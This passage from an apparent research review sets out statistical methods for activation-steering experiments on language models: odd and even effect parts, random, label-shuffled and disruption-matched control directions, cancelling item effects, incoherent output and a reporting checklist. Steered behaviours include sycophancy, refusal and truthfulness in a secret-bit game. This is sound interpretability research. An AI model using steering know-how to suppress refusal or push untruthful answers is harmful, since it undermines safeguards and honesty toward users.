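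Sharing seeds seems to have done little to narrow the 95 per cent intervals. If the seeds had kept the stories similar, differences from the unsteered stories would have varied least at the smallest dose. But the intervals were 8 to 9 percentage points wide at a setting of 1, barely narrower than at 16. An unsteered story had about nine events, about 40 per cent of them social. By a rough calculation that treats each event as an independent draw, two unrelated sets of 100 stories would also give an interval about 9 points wide. All the stories had the same prompt, so pairing could not reduce variation between prompts either.

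When the metric requires longer text, the experimenter can generate several samples per prompt and dose and average them before calculating O and E.

The same data show why it helps to test the odd part directly. At a setting of 4, the positive dose raised the share of social events by 5.9 points relative to the unsteered stories, and the negative dose lowered it by 5.6. After correcting for the two comparisons, Jung and colleagues got a p-value of 0.055 for each change, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The odd part is 5.7 points and contains no noise from the unsteered stories. If the sets of stories varied independently and by similar amounts, its standard error would be half that of either change, or about 1.3 points, which would put the odd part about 4.5 standard errors from zero.

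### Random, shuffled and disruption-matched directions

Testing a vector at opposite doses does not show whether a different vector would have worked equally well. Raj tested this with three kinds of control direction in four models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The steering vectors were differences of means for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj measured the probability of the answer matching the behaviour, normalised over the two options. Raj chose the layers and doses using one set of questions and measured the effects on another, counting a change in the intended direction as a gain.

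The average gain was 0.124, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.105 to 0.144. For each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and dose, Raj tested 20 directions of each control type. The figures below pool the results from all four models:

| Control | Construction | Average gain | Settings where the steering vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | A random direction with the same length as the steering vector | 0.001 | 96% |
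| Label-shuffled | The positive and negative labels swap at random within each training pair, and the result keeps the original length | 0.001 | 72% |
| Disruption-matched | A random direction whose dose changes next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount | 0.003 | 84% |

A norm-matched direction tests whether adding any vector of the same length would work, but an arbitrary direction might disturb the network less than the steering vector does. The disruption-matched control therefore adjusts the dose until the two disturb the network by a similar amount. Raj measured disruption by KL divergence on 48 prompts about other behaviours and accepted a match within 10 per cent. Matching succeeded in 94.7 per cent of attempts overall, but in only 82 per cent for Mistral.

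Label-shuffled directions come from the same activations as the steering vector, so they test whether the extraction procedure alone could produce the effect. However, they can also retain part of the true vector, with a random sign. Suppose each training pair's difference equals the true vector plus unrelated noise three times as long. After shuffling, averaging and restoring the length, the direction will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 or −0.3 with the true vector. For a random direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the typical magnitude is only about 0.016. This may explain why the shuffled controls were harder to beat even though their average gain was near zero.

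Those averages could be near zero even if every random control direction changed the behaviour. Raj counted increases as gains for positive doses and decreases as gains for negative doses, so the gains are O + E and O − E. Averaging them cancels the even effect, E. Odd effects can also cancel between random directions, as in the sycophancy study.

The random direction in the story experiment lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at a setting of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. For the steering vector at 16, the odd part is 20.7 points and the even part is −3.6 when both are measured from the unsteered stories. Measuring from the random direction instead leaves the odd part at 20.7, because the same reference is subtracted from both doses and cancels, but changes the even part to 3.0. Jung and colleagues used the random direction with only one sign, so we cannot tell whether its effect was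 odd or even.

Ferraz and colleagues also found a nonzero effect from a random direction in a Llama model, though not in two Qwen models. For games where each player has a clearly better action, the real vector had a larger effect in both Qwen models than each of three directions fitted to shuffled game labels. Three controls are too few for a conventional significance test, because the p-value can't be lower than 1/4 even if the real vector has a larger effect than all of them. Reaching 1/20 requires at least 19 controls.

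The controls answer different questions:

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite dose | A disturbance that has the same effect with either sign | Anything that reverses with the vector |
| Swapped answers | A preference for a letter or position | Other properties in the contrast |
| Norm-matched direction | An effect that most pushes of this length would produce | Whether the steering vector is unusually disruptive |
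| Disruption-matched direction | An effect of changing the model's predictions by this amount | Whether the vector represents the intended concept |
| Label-shuffled direction | An effect of the examples and extraction method without the labels | Another property that follows the labels |
| Vector for a suspected confound | That particular explanation, if the vector has no effect | Confounds that nobody has suspected |

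The experimenter should also apply random and shuffled directions with both signs, as Kelkar and colleagues did with their random vectors. The experimenter can then compare the odd part of the effect with the controls' odd parts and the even part with the controls' even parts.

### When individual responses cancel

An average odd part of zero can mean that the vector has no effect, or that it moves half the items up and the other half down. Jayabahu's steering tests on the secret-bit game contain an extreme example. At one layer of a Gemma model, a dose of 0.92 times the typical activation length completely controlled the answers:

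| Trials | Truthful answers, negative dose | Truthful answers, positive dose | Odd part |
|---|---|---|---|
| True bit is 1 | 0% | 100% | 50 points |
| True bit is 0 | 100% | 0% | −50 points |
| Equal mix | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The vector pushed the answer towards 1 or 0 regardless of which was true. A study that reported only the overall rate of truthful answers would find no odd effect.

The same problem can occur within a group. In another test, at a deeper layer, moving from a negative to a positive dose raised the number of truthful answers from 185 to 264, out of 504 trials with a true bit of 1. The net change of 79 could mean that 79 trials became truthful and none became false, or that 264 became truthful and 185 became false. Jayabahu did not keep results for individual trials, so the number of changes in each direction is unknown.

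If an experimenter reports only the average, effects of opposite sign can cancel, and collecting more data will not reveal this. Suppose 50 items have an odd part of 0.5 and 50 have −0.5. The average is zero with a standard error of 0.05, which looks like precise evidence of no effect. We recommend calculating the odd part for each item and reporting its average, its standard deviation and the share of items with each sign. For sampled text, some differences between items will be due to chance, so each item needs repeated samples. If a known property predicts the sign, such as the true bit or the initially preferred answer, it can be treated as another switch. This extends the published practice of counting wrong-way examples.

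Pooling can also create an apparent effect. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in a model's written reasoning and tested whether steering could change how the model continued. They used three groups of 66 examples, in which the model had respectively ignored the error, corrected it and followed it to a wrong answer. An early summary showed the error rate rising from 5.3 to 30.3 per cent. But within each group the rate barely changed with the dose, staying at 0 per cent, between 0 and 3 per cent, and between 88 and 97 per cent. An equal mix of the three groups averages about 31 per cent at any dose, so the apparent rise came from pooling rather than steering.

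### Incoherent output

The way a study handles incoherent text affects both the odd and even parts of the response. Jung and colleagues kept every story and scored any story without events as zero. In a pilot with a Gemma model, a setting of 8 lowered the score by 11.7 points with the positive dose and 13.9 with the negative one, so the odd part was 1.1 points and the even part was −12.8. A judge model flagged 22 of 30 stories as degenerate at the positive dose and 29 of 30 at the negative dose. At a setting of 16, none of the steered stories contained any events, so they all scored zero and the even part was exactly −y(0).

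Raj instead excluded incoherent text from a test in which models answered open-ended prompts. If a response had not ended after 4,096 tokens, Raj removed the negative, unsteered and positive responses to that prompt, so that all doses were compared on the same prompts. The rule excluded 12 of 288 such groups of responses, all from one Llama model. Seven failed under negative steering for refusal and five under positive steering for hallucination.

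A judge model scored the remaining responses from 0 to 4. The odd and even parts, calculated here from the average scores, differ greatly between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Negative dose | No steering | Positive dose | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0 | 0.22 |

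Steering worked in both directions for sycophancy, but both doses increased hallucination by the same average amount. Steering along random directions would show whether any disturbance of that size has this effect, but Raj used this control only in the multiple-choice tests.

Keeping incoherent text in the analysis measures the full effect of the intervention, including the damage. Excluding it estimates the effect only on prompts where the model remains coherent, and those prompts may be unusual. It is best to report both results and the number of failures at each dose. In the story experiment, for example, seven of 100 stories had no events at the largest positive dose, compared with one at the largest negative dose.

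### A reporting checklist

Published studies already report many of these items, but the full list is a proposal for paired experiments:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The layer, token positions, source of the vector and meaning of a positive dose |
| Doses | Every dose tested with each sign, its size relative to the typical activation length, and how the experimenter chose the main dose |
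| Unperturbed response | y(0) for the same prompts, formats and numerical precision, with the same seeds if the model samples text |
| Metric | The logit difference where possible, and separate rates for refusing, choosing "unknown" or giving an invalid answer |
| Odd and even parts | Both averages at each dose, with intervals that keep all the runs for an item together |
| Individual responses | The spread of the odd part across items, the share with each sign, and results for relevant groups |
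| Prompt switches | Results for each answer order and letter assignment, as well as the average |
| Control directions | The type and number of directions, how the experimenter matched them, and their odd and even parts |
| Incoherent output | The exclusion rule, the number of failures at each dose, and results with and without the excluded items |
| Selection | Which data the experimenter used to choose the vector, layer and dose, and how many alternatives they tried |
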